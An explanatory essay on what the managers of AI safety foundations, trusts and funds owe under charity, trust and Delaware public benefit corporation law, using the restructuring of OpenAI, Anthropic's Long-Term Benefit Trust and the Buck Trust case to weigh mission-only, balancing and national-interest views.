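# Whether the managers of AI safety foundations and trusts should serve only their stated mission

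## The bodies that hold money and power for AI safety, and what their managers owe

Several foundations, trusts and funds hold money or control companies for the declared purpose of making artificial intelligence safe or beneficial. Some only make grants. Two choose directors of leading AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of the company behind ChatGPT, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The people who run these bodies are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to use their power for other people or for a purpose, and not for themselves. People disagree about what fiduciaries may take into account when they use that power.

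Suppose a foundation controls an AI company that has a new model ready to sell, and the foundation's directors have doubts about the model's safety. A six-month delay would allow more testing, but it would also cost the company several billion dollars in sales, hurt the outside investors who own much of the stock, and perhaps let a foreign rival release first. May the directors consider those losses? In *Enterprise Foundations*, Jones asks whether the law requires a tax-exempt parent to use its control in keeping with the reason for its exemption, or whether the parent owes duties to the other shareholders, who invested to make money.

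Directors will probably have to answer this question under pressure. In November 2023 the board that then governed OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) interpret the episode as a tension between the organisation's mission-oriented and profit-seeking arms.

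### Four kinds of body

An independent grant-maker gives money away and runs no company. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large one in AI safety. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its managers decide whom to fund and what to invest in, but they never have to decide whether to release a model.

Company-funded safety funds get their money from the developers whose products their grantees study. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, under the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body. What the managers of such a fund owe depends heavily on its legal form. If the fund is a charity, its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, even when a donor company chose them. If it is only a programme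 inside an industry association, it has no charitable purpose of its own to which its managers could owe loyalty, and they answer to the association.

A charity that controls a company has far more direct influence. European lawyers call this an enterprise foundation, and Eldar and Orberg list Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex as companies controlled by one. They define control as decisive influence over the firm's operations, typically through a majority of the votes or the power to appoint the board. The OpenAI Foundation fits this definition because it appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity and not a private foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Critics in that article object that it has essentially the same board as the company.

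The noncharitable purpose trust is the least familiar of the four. It has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, the people for whom the trustee of an ordinary private trust manages property. "Noncharitable" means only that the trust lacks charitable status; its aim may still be public-spirited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a trust of this kind. Its trustees elect most of the directors who oversee the company, but do not manage the company themselves.

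OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit identified in its founding certificate. Above each company is a mission controller, a foundation or trust that holds power over the company in order to protect its mission. A decision to delay a model can therefore involve the managers of both the company and its mission controller, who have different duties.

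### Care, loyalty and obedience

American lawyers usually say that a charity's directors owe three duties, which the law firm Weil (2013) defines in its guide for nonprofit boards. The duty of care is to act in good faith and as an ordinarily prudent person would in a similar position. The duty of loyalty is to act in what the director reasonably believes to be the organisation's best interests. The duty of obedience is to stay within the organisation's purposes and see that it pursues its mission.

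For a charity director, the duty of care is mostly a duty of oversight. A foundation board that allowed the release of the model in the opening example without asking for the safety results would probably breach that duty, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Aprill and Horwitz (2025), in *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, point out that the duty may require more of directors in a complex charity than in a simple one. A charity that controls an AI company is among the most complex.

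Loyalty matters more to the dispute. In 2021 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, which courts treat as persuasive but not binding. It requires directors to act in good faith and do what they reasonably think best for the charity "in light of its purposes". A private trustee owes loyalty to beneficiaries, but most charities have no identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce such a duty. Directors therefore owe loyalty to the charity's purposes, according to a comment reproduced in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*. The Institute's *Restatement* concludes that the best thing for a charity may be to dissolve and give its assets to another charity with similar purposes. Directors who protect a foundation's wealth or standing at the expense of its purpose have therefore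 misunderstood their duty.

Directors can be disloyal in two ways. They can enrich themselves (self-dealing) or serve another party's interests (divided allegiance). Aprill and Horwitz (Horwitz led the drafting of the Restatement) concentrate on divided allegiance. They examine student trustees at universities, hospital systems that control local hospitals, and public officials on charity boards, and conclude that the duty is the same no matter how or why a member got the seat. A student trustee who votes as the students' delegate is not doing a trustee's job, and by the same reasoning, neither is a foundation director who votes as the delegate of investors or a government.

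Under this rule, a director may still pursue revenue but must be able to explain how the money serves the purpose. For example, the director may reasonably believe that sales pay for safety research, or that a company with no customers has no influence on how the technology develops. Aprill and Horwitz add that a charity's own documents may modify these duties but may not nullify them.

The trustees of a Delaware purpose trust start from a similar position but can end up with much weaker duties. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* chapter requires a trustee who manages property to show the care, skill and prudence of someone familiar with such matters. It then allows the trust deed to expand, restrict or eliminate almost any duty, including the standard of care. The deed cannot excuse wilful misconduct, which the statute defines as intentional wrongdoing, meaning malice, fraud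 or the pursuit of an unconscionable advantage. Negligence, gross negligence and recklessness fall outside that definition, so a deed could excuse trustees who recklessly elect unfit directors. Anyone who wants to know what the trustees of a particular purpose trust owe therefore has to read its deed.

PBC directors owe care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter adds the duty to balance. That duty is easy to satisfy, because an informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. On the same facts, directors could meet that standard whether they delayed the model or released it. They also owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public's interest in the stated benefit. The campaign Not For Private Gain objected to OpenAI's restructuring partly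 on the ground that the company's directors would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission "above all else" unless its certificate changed the default.

A PBC director, like any other company director, must obey the company's certificate of incorporation, but corporate lawyers rarely discuss this duty of obedience. Palmiter (2011), in *Duty of Obedience*, calls it the forgotten duty.

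### Whether obedience is a separate duty

Everyone in this debate agrees that a charity's directors may not ignore its purpose. They disagree about whether departing from that purpose is a wrong in its own right or one form of disloyalty.

The duty of obedience comes from charitable trust law, where the trustee's primary duty is to comply strictly with the trust's express terms, according to Modern Healthcare (2006). Some courts have extended it to charitable corporations. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York judge called it axiomatic that a charity's board must ensure that the charity carries out its mission, and named this the duty of obedience. Georgia's Supreme Court quoted the passage in 2005, when it stopped the board of Shorter College from dissolving the college and moving its assets to a new foundation. In *Articulating a duty of obedience in the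 nonprofit sector*, Carrier reads the New York cases as treating obedience as distinct from care and loyalty, and wants legislatures or courts elsewhere to do the same. Carrier argues that a dedicated cause of action would expose mission drift early in a lawsuit and push boards to change their purposes openly, by amendment, rather than by habit.

Faul and Kumaran (2026), in *Unruly Boards*, take the other side. They find a separate duty of obedience impractical and largely redundant, and would abolish it but keep obedience as a principle that underlies the other duties. The American Law Institute leaned the same way early on. A draft comment from its nonprofit project, quoted in the outline *Nonprofit Governance*, states that the Institute's principles "do not employ the terminology of a duty of obedience". The project began in 2000 and became the Restatement in 2014, according to The ALI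 Adviser's *Project Spotlight Restatement of the Law Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*. The published rule on loyalty includes the charity's purposes, so it now covers much of what the duty of obedience used to cover.

*Obedience as the Foundation* reverses the argument and derives the duties of care and loyalty from the duty of obedience. According to the paper, this older duty also explains why founders can control a trust after they die, and why nobody can control a business in that way.

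Whether obedience is a separate duty or part of loyalty matters in one kind of case, when honest and careful directors get the purpose wrong. Under the Restatement's loyalty rule, a judge asks whether the directors' belief was reasonable. Under a separate duty of obedience, as Modern Healthcare describes it, the judge asks whether the decision actually furthered the charitable purposes, even if the directors were loyal and careful and would otherwise enjoy the business judgment rule, the presumption that protects honest and informed decisions. A foundation board that releases the doubtful model because it sincerely thinks a larger market share will help safety in the long run would probably survive a claim of disloyalty, but strict obedience would put it at more risk. A board that releases the model simply to please investors fails under either approach, so the distinction matters less for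 AI foundations than the amount of debate about it suggests.

### Fixing and changing a purpose

All of these duties refer to a governing document. For a charitable corporation or a PBC, this is the certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with the state. For a trust, it is the deed. The written purpose is the one stated in that document. An implied purpose is one that people infer from other sources, such as speeches, appeals to donors or the founders' letters.

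OpenAI's original nonprofit illustrates how much can depend on which text is taken as the mission. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) locate its legal purposes in the Delaware certificate, which provided for the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. Its 2021 tax return described the mission as building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity, without any need to generate a financial return. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz use the tax returns to interpret the certificate, not to replace it. Neither statement of purpose contains the word "safe", so a director who meant to serve only the written purpose would have had to argue that delaying a release would benefit the public.

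A purpose is also less binding if it is easy to change. Lawyers and campaigners use the term "mission lock" for a legal arrangement that stops anyone from changing the purpose or putting other interests ahead of it. The strength of the lock depends on the organization's legal form.

- **Charitable corporations.** Modern nonprofit statutes generally give boards wide power to amend the purposes and to spend unrestricted money on the new ones. Gifts that donors made for a particular use stay tied to that use.
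- **PBCs.** In 2017 the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter still had a section that prescribed special votes for certain amendments and mergers. The current subchapter has none, which leaves the ordinary corporate procedure of a board resolution and a majority of the voting stock, unless the certificate demands more.
- **Purpose trusts.** Delaware bars its courts from changing the purpose while the trust can still lawfully serve one. It does allow modification by written consent. Since August 2025 each serving "enforcer", the person whose job is to hold the trustees to the deed, must agree or at least not object, though the deed can provide otherwise.

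Insiders may be able to loosen a purpose trust's terms fairly easily if they all agree and the deed allows it, though it is hard for a judge to do so.

When a purpose fails altogether, the managers can ask a court to redirect the property to a purpose close to the original. This doctrine is called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". According to Brody (2004), courts traditionally try to reconstruct what the donor would have wanted had they known of the change in circumstances. Under the D.C. Code's *Cy pres* section, which is typical of American statutes, a court may act when a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful.

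Delaware's version is narrower, though unusually it also covers noncharitable purposes. The Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter permits cy pres only where the purpose has become unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose, and even then the deed can direct a different outcome. *In re Latimer Trust*, a Delaware Court of Chancery decision, held a trust to its purpose over a very small matter. A settlor (the person who creates a trust) had left money to maintain two burial lots. The cemetery and the trustee asked for three percent of the fund's value each year for the upkeep of the whole cemetery. The court refused because neither cy pres nor the related doctrine of deviation justified the change.

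Expense and inconvenience are therefore not enough to justify cy pres in Delaware. If a safety mission became more expensive or inconvenient to pursue because rivals were releasing faster, it would still be lawful and possible to pursue, so cy pres would not release the managers from it. Statutes like the District of Columbia's, which use the words "impracticable" and "wasteful", leave a little more room for argument. In both places, a judge makes the decision, not the managers.

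### Who can take the managers to court

State attorneys general enforce the duties of a charity's directors. Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that donors and intended beneficiaries generally cannot. Aprill and Horwitz report that courts routinely dismiss suits by students who want their universities to divest from some industry, because the students lack standing, the legal right to bring the claim. If a charity's purpose is to benefit humanity, only one or two public officials can act for its about eight billion beneficiaries.

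Writing about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita raises the standard objection that attorneys general are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. Tallarita also doubts that founders could solve the problem with a tighter contract, since no contract can specify when to dismiss a chief executive or how to weigh a business need against a social one. The board therefore keeps its discretion, and outsiders need both the power and a strong incentive to challenge it. Aprill and Horwitz agree that resources may be short, and add that attorneys general who do enforce the duty of loyalty tend to pursue self-dealing, which is easier to identify and prosecute than divided allegiance.

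There is evidence on the other side. Latsonas recounts that the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated at length with OpenAI over its restructuring and raised the possibility of blocking it, and that the company went ahead in October 2025 only after securing their approval. This was real enforcement against a very rich opponent, but it concerned a single public transaction in which the officials had obvious leverage. By contrast, releasing a model a few months too early involves no theft or merger, and the officials might hear of it from the news.

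Only the larger stockholders of a PBC can sue to enforce the balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. For an AI company valued at $500 billion, the threshold would be $10 billion of stock before a listing and $2 million after it. Latsonas suggests that the attorney general also oversees PBCs, but that is hard to reconcile with the Delaware Code on enforcing the balance, because the Code bars any such action unless the plaintiffs hold the required stock. An attorney general has firmer authority over a company like OpenAI Group through the charity that controls it. The stockholders who qualify to sue are mostly people who lose money when a model is late, so they have much more reason to complain that a company gives its mission too much weight than too little.

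Who can enforce a purpose trust in Delaware depends on the deed and a recent statute. *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* rewrote the rules in August 2025 and applies to trusts regardless of when they were created. The deed may name an enforcer. If it names none, or the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the trust's purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" does not qualify, so a citizen could not apply on the basis of concern about AI alone. The deed may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. The settlor can sue under Delaware's general trust law, and the Act gives the attorney general no supervisory role.

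A purpose trust can have a watchful, well-funded enforcer, which most charities can't count on, but its founders can also pick an enforcer for being agreeable. The Act makes enforcers fiduciaries by default, but the trust deed can override this.

### Three views of what managers may weigh

The mission-only view is that managers may consider only the stated mission, so sales lost to a delay matter only to the extent that losing them would harm the mission. The balancing view is that managers may, or should, weigh investors' interests and commercial success alongside the mission. The national-interest view is that managers may, or should, weigh a country's security, economy or technological lead.

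## The case for serving only the stated mission

The Not For Private Gain campaign made the fullest case for the mission-only view in 2025, when it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates signed its first open letter. They opposed a plan in which a public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would give up control, hold shares and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI had complained that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not for Private Gain (2025) replied that the board could already consider investors and employees whenever this advanced the charitable purpose, but could not favour them at the purpose's expense.

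The signatories accepted that a commercial company might build advanced AI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had promised more than an ordinary company does, had benefited from the promise, and now wanted to drop it under the pressure it had foreseen.

### Money given for a purpose

Donors gave OpenAI's nonprofit $130.5 million, and the public contributed through tax relief for charities and their donors. Both contributed because of a stated purpose, so managers who spend the money on something else, however worthy, are using it without permission. The campaign cites two California cases in support. *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* limits charitable gifts to the purposes for which the charity received them. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the court asked whether a new use was consistent with the charity's purpose and treated whether it was desirable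 as irrelevant.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that every investor and employee would sign an agreement to put its founding principles first, even if they lost their whole stake. An investor who loses money because the board delays a model had therefore agreed to that risk.

Lawyers often add that people will give less if managers can change the purpose later. Dale (2017) traces the idea to Chief Justice John Marshall, who thought donors give partly because they believe their arrangements will last. The evidence for this is thin, and in *The Buck Trust*, Dale (1987) knew of no data on whether looser rules deter donors. The argument from donors' permission does not depend on whether giving would fall, but it applies less well to a noncharitable purpose trust, which has no charitable tax relief and may have no donors among the public.

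### One aim that outsiders can check

Suppose a foundation's directors are allowed to consider safety, revenue and national advantage. They can then justify delaying a model by citing safety, or releasing it by citing revenue. Because there is no agreed way to weigh these aims against each other, an outsider can rarely show that the directors chose wrongly.

Trust law deals with this problem through the sole-interest rule, which requires a trustee to act only for the beneficiaries or, in a charitable trust, only for the charitable purpose. *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience*, by Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, defends the rule in a study of trustees who want to invest with environmental or social aims. Under the rule, a mixed motive is itself a breach. The person who sues does not have to prove a loss, and the trustee cannot defend the second motive as admirable or harmless. The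 paper cites a Connecticut case, *Conway v. Emeny*, for the point that a trustee who wants to help a worthy project is disloyal even if the trustee has nothing to gain personally.

Company directors usually work under a looser "best interest" rule, which lets a fiduciary with a conflict of interest defend a decision as fair. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff explain that the stricter rule makes sense when decisions made under a conflict seldom help the beneficiaries and the beneficiaries are badly placed to monitor them. Forbidding all such decisions is then cheaper than examining each one in court. The American Law Institute, in its restatement of trust law, similarly prefers to remove "the occasions of temptation" rather than catch trustees who give in.

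An AI safety foundation clearly meets the monitoring condition, since almost none of its beneficiaries can sue. Whether it meets the other condition is less clear, because a decision that pleases investors may often help the mission too.

Most charities are corporations, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff note that these typically follow the best-interest rule. OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, so a court probably would not impose the sole-interest rule on it in full, though its directors could adopt that rule and perhaps should. Some scholars would relax the sole-interest rule even for trusts. Langbein (2005) calls it unsound in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*.

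A manager with a single aim can still present a commercial decision as a safety decision. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff rely on the duty of prudence to prevent this, because it requires trustees to document the analysis supporting their stated motive and keep it up to date. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain campaign hoped that the attorneys general would similarly require OpenAI to keep written records, made at the time, showing that the mission alone had decided important safety questions.

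### An advocate with no other client

Investors can already influence an AI company's decisions. In OpenAI's funding rounds before the first letter, they insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them take money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. The public has no comparable leverage. If the managers of the mission controller also weigh investors' interests, those interests count twice, once in the company's own decisions and again in the body that is supposed to check them. On this argument, the mission controller should leave arguing for revenue to the people who already do it.

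OpenAI's leaders once reasoned similarly. When they brought in outside investors in 2019, they added safeguards to keep the mission first. Altman described several to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The campaign listed six safeguards that the restructuring threatened. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

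| Safeguard | Why the campaign wanted to keep it |
|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | A PBC's board has to weigh stockholders' financial interests in its decisions |
| Directors owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Only stockholders could enforce a PBC's duties, and they have strong reasons to want more profit |
| A cap on investors' profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Most of the wealth from AGI should go to the public |
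| A majority of independent directors | People with a financial stake should not settle conflicts between investors and the mission |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit could subsidise access or hand control to a government body |
| A promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI first | A late race could leave no time for safety precautions |

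In May 2025, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that the power to elect directors would not be enough. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission with the interests of investors and others, whoever elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked for a certificate of incorporation that put the mission above every other interest. It also asked for either a stronger nonprofit board that could dismiss directors and executives or another independent means of enforcement.

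The campaign's evidence suggests that a legal duty has a limited effect. Its first letter lists press reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date and never gave a safety team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. If those reports are right, this happened while the nonprofit had full legal control and its directors owed their duty to the mission alone. Not for Private Gain answers that the duty at least gives the attorneys general something to enforce. That is a fair answer, but the safeguard then depends on two busy public offices.

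### Why control might have no price

The campaign argued that control of OpenAI was different from the assets charities routinely sell, even though a foundation can usually do more good with more money. The nonprofit's purpose concerns how AGI turns out for humanity, and its control of a leading developer let it decide directly how that company tested and released its systems. After selling control, it would have to buy influence through grants or shares, and the signatories thought no sum could buy back as much influence as it already had. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

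They also doubted that the nonprofit would receive anything for its control. OpenAI said the nonprofit would exchange its economic interest for shares of fair value. Those shares would pay for the economic interest, but the published plan gave no dollar value for its control.

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. The signatories argued that giving up control was such a threat, so the directors would breach their duty by approving it, even if they had no personal stake and the price was fair.

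The campaign's other precedent is a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. According to the letter, the court found that even a premium for control would not compensate the trust. In one respect, the argument against selling control is stronger for OpenAI's nonprofit, because it was proposing to sell its main means of pursuing its purpose. The Hershey trust existed to support a school, which could operate without control of the company.

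No court ruled on the argument, because the attorneys general settled with OpenAI in October 2025 on terms that left the nonprofit with part of its control. The claim that control is priceless also assumes that the company will stay among the leaders and that the directors will be willing to use their power when it costs money. If either assumption is false, a large endowment for independent safety research could easily be worth more than control.

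### The Buck Trust

The mission-only view is easy to accept when the mission is plainly the most important thing at stake, but harder when the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, as many people believed of the Buck Trust.

Beryl Buck of Marin County, across the Golden Gate from San Francisco, died in 1975. In her will she left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". Her estate included oil shares valued at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Shell bought them in 1979 for $253 million, and by early 1987 the trust held about $450 million. Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported complaints that some of the money had gone to frivolities, including houseboat berths and lessons in French gardening.

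The San Francisco Foundation, which served Marin and four other counties, decided how to spend the Buck Trust's income. It could vary donors' restrictions without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 its committee voted four to two, with one abstention, to lift the Marin restriction. The foundation then asked a court to lift it under cy pres, so that some of the income could go to the other four counties. The foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* recalls "tremendous pressure" from community groups outside Marin. This gives some support to a sole-interest rule, since the pressure on a trustee may come from people with a very good cause.

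The case depended on whether spending the money in Marin was "impracticable", since, according to Dale, nobody seriously argued that it was illegal or impossible. The foundation said it was impracticable because the trust had grown so large and the neighbouring counties were so much needier. This was difficult to argue because, a year before the petition, the foundation's own director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five years.

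The trial began in February 1986, and Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so it called its own staff to criticise grants they had made. This enraged the charities that had received the grants. In July the foundation withdrew the petition and resigned. Some of its allies continued the case, and on 15 August the judge refused to apply cy pres, finding that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much the trust was worth. Lawyers on all sides took more than $12 million in fees from the trust.

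Nobody appealed, so this is one trial judge's decision, and Dale thinks it left the law unchanged. California courts were already strict about changing a trust's purpose. In *Estate of Puckett*, the California Courts of Appeal (1980) cited an earlier ruling that the original purpose must be permanently impossible or impractical before a court changes it. The court also quoted a leading treatise that counts having more income than the purpose can absorb as a type of impossibility. The San Francisco Foundation never claimed that the trust's income exceeded what Marin could absorb.

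A hypothetical trust, set up in 2019, may fund only research into doctored pictures that fool image-recognition software. Its trustees now believe that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are far more dangerous. Under the reasoning in Buck, a judge would consider whether image-recognition researchers can still use the money, which they can, and not which research prevents more harm. The trustees would have a case only if that research had died out or could not use all the fund's income.

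Trustees would still have some room within the wording. Dale points out that the will restricted where the trustees spent Buck's money, not who could benefit, so a project in Marin could help people anywhere. Similarly, the trustees of the imaginary fund could support work on how AI agents misread pictures. A charitable corporation would have more freedom, since its board can usually amend its purposes.

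The Buck case also weakens an argument that AI foundations may be tempted to make, that an unexpected windfall justifies a wider purpose. The law professor John Simon argued that Beryl Buck might have wanted to share a fortune she never expected, but the judge disagreed. OpenAI's nonprofit has had a much bigger windfall. It raised $130.5 million in donations, and its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If the judge was right about Buck, such growth does not by itself entitle managers to widen a foundation's purpose.

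### Whether a broad mission constrains anyone

Founders can avoid the problem in Buck by writing a broad purpose. "Benefiting all of humanity" will probably never go out of date, but it rules out very little. In 1987 Judge Thompson held hearings to choose major projects for the Buck trust and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, had to decide which of 21 proposals would most likely benefit "all humankind". The county boundary had settled the earlier dispute, but a test this broad could hardly have eliminated many of the 21.

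The main objection to the mission-only view is that managers with one vague aim can justify almost anything, which is the same fault its supporters find in managers with several aims. One OpenAI director could sincerely say that an early release benefits humanity because more people get a useful tool sooner, while another could say the same of a delay because it prevents accidents.

The campaign saw this danger in a policy paper where OpenAI described its mission in a way that could make building useful AI tools the main means of fulfilling it. Not For Private Gain observed that nothing in that reading would distinguish OpenAI from a conventional AI company.

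Defenders of the view can reply that even a broad mission limits the reasons managers may give. Managers who say that investors will lose money must also claim that the loss would harm humanity, and outsiders can test that claim against evidence. Not for Private Gain applied this test to OpenAI's argument that it needed a competitive advantage. The argument assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before its rivals, and the signatories cited the rushed tests and the broken promise on computing power as reasons to doubt that. They added that if the worry was that a Chinese company might get there first, OpenAI could give its computing power and staff to another American developer or to the government. Nobody could use evidence in this way to test a claim that the directors had struck the right balance between humanity and profit.

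This reply has some force, but it assumes that managers give their reasons and that someone with authority examines them. Making the mission more specific is a more dependable remedy. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, includes the promise to stop competing and start helping. Under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone, so directors cannot treat winning the race as the mission. The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter, but the campaign concedes that the promise to stop competing is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. Founders who want firmer limits would have to write such promises into the certificate and accept the risk that the promises will one day look like a mistake, as Buck's restriction to Marin did.

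## The case for weighing commercial success as well

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend weighing commercial success alongside the mission, and both describe the two as compatible. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the restructuring of October 2025 as a way to make "mission and commercial success advance together". Anthropic had already chosen to be a public benefit corporation for similar reasons. Both companies argue that making advanced AI safe requires a great deal of money and a place near the front of the field.

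### Why the companies joined mission and profit

OpenAI made its case in May 2025, after a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) stresses the cost of computing power. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Donations could not keep up. By 2025 Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI in a single year, about 500 times what donors had ever given OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers warned that without more capital, richer companies with no charitable mission would overtake it and control AGI.

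Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023, when it said that its safety research depends on building frontier models, the most capable of their time, and that sales help to pay for them. A laboratory that studied only older models could miss dangers that appear in stronger ones. Anthropic added that the public benefit and stockholders' returns do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. It wanted to be a public benefit corporation for decisions where they might, such as whether to release a particular system, because that form lets directors consider harm to people who have no contract with the company. These people include victims of AI-assisted attacks, who have no chance to bargain with the company or refuse to pay it, as customers do.

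Anthropic also wants to influence its rivals through what it calls a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described one way this works. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become much more interested in the practice. This works only if talented people want to join the company. TheZvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes the story but objects that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI faster, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

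Profit can also pay for philanthropy. After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, so each 10% rise in the company's value adds about $13 billion to the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation also has a warrant (a right to acquire more shares) that pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. But a delay now costs money to the Foundation, which is supposed to be willing to order one.

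Investors wanted more than a shared interest in success. At the end of 2024, OpenAI said that investors funding it at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". According to its lawyers' letter, many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer ordinary shares.

Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* why OpenAI's old cap on profits was hard to sell to investors. Venture capitalists expect most startups to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, and a cap reduces what they earn from those successes. A cap can also make investors less willing to support safety measures. Weiss imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million,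 because of its cost. An owner with no cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the value rises and loses $5 million if it falls, and so has a financial reason to oppose the feature.

Most of these arguments are compatible with the mission-only view, which already lets directors pursue revenue that serves the mission. Only the argument about attracting investors requires directors to value investors' returns for their own sake. People who invest billions want to know that directors will still care about their money when it no longer helps the mission. Yet OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft and others after 2019 on terms that put the mission first. Those terms made fundraising harder, probably much harder at the scale OpenAI wanted by 2024, but not impossible.

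### The Delaware balancing test

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may protect the public only as a means of increasing long-term stockholder value, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the interests of both the public and the stockholders for their own sake.

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code require the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated public benefit. That benefit can be a reduction in harm, so it can include lowering the risk of catastrophe. Under its certificate of incorporation, Anthropic must develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". When a company's purpose is that broad, the public benefit largely overlaps with the interests of the people affected, so directors are mostly balancing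 stockholders' interests against everyone else's.

The Code sets no weights and does not define "balance". One board could give the mission nine-tenths of the weight and another one-tenth, and both could comply. A board that gave either side no weight would breach the duty, at least on paper.

A challenger must also overcome the Code's protection for informed and disinterested decisions, which the Delaware Court of Chancery first applied in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, the student lender in the case, was running short of cash and took a rescue from two existing lenders that let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who approved it. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders in a sale of control, a rule known as the Revlon doctrine. The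 court held that PBC directors have no such duty because they must balance stockholders' interests with other interests.

The stockholders lost, having conceded that the directors were independent and complained only that the board had not looked hard enough for a better price. They did not challenge how it balanced the other interests. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that the statute works like the business judgment rule and protects board decisions except in cases of waste, meaning a decision so bad that it is irrational. The court left open whether it might examine a sale of control more closely in another case. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, also expect boards to have significant protection. Simmerman helped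 design Anthropic's trust.

The ruling helps directors who want to delay a model, since stockholders who sue only over lost money will probably fail. It equally protects directors who release a model early.

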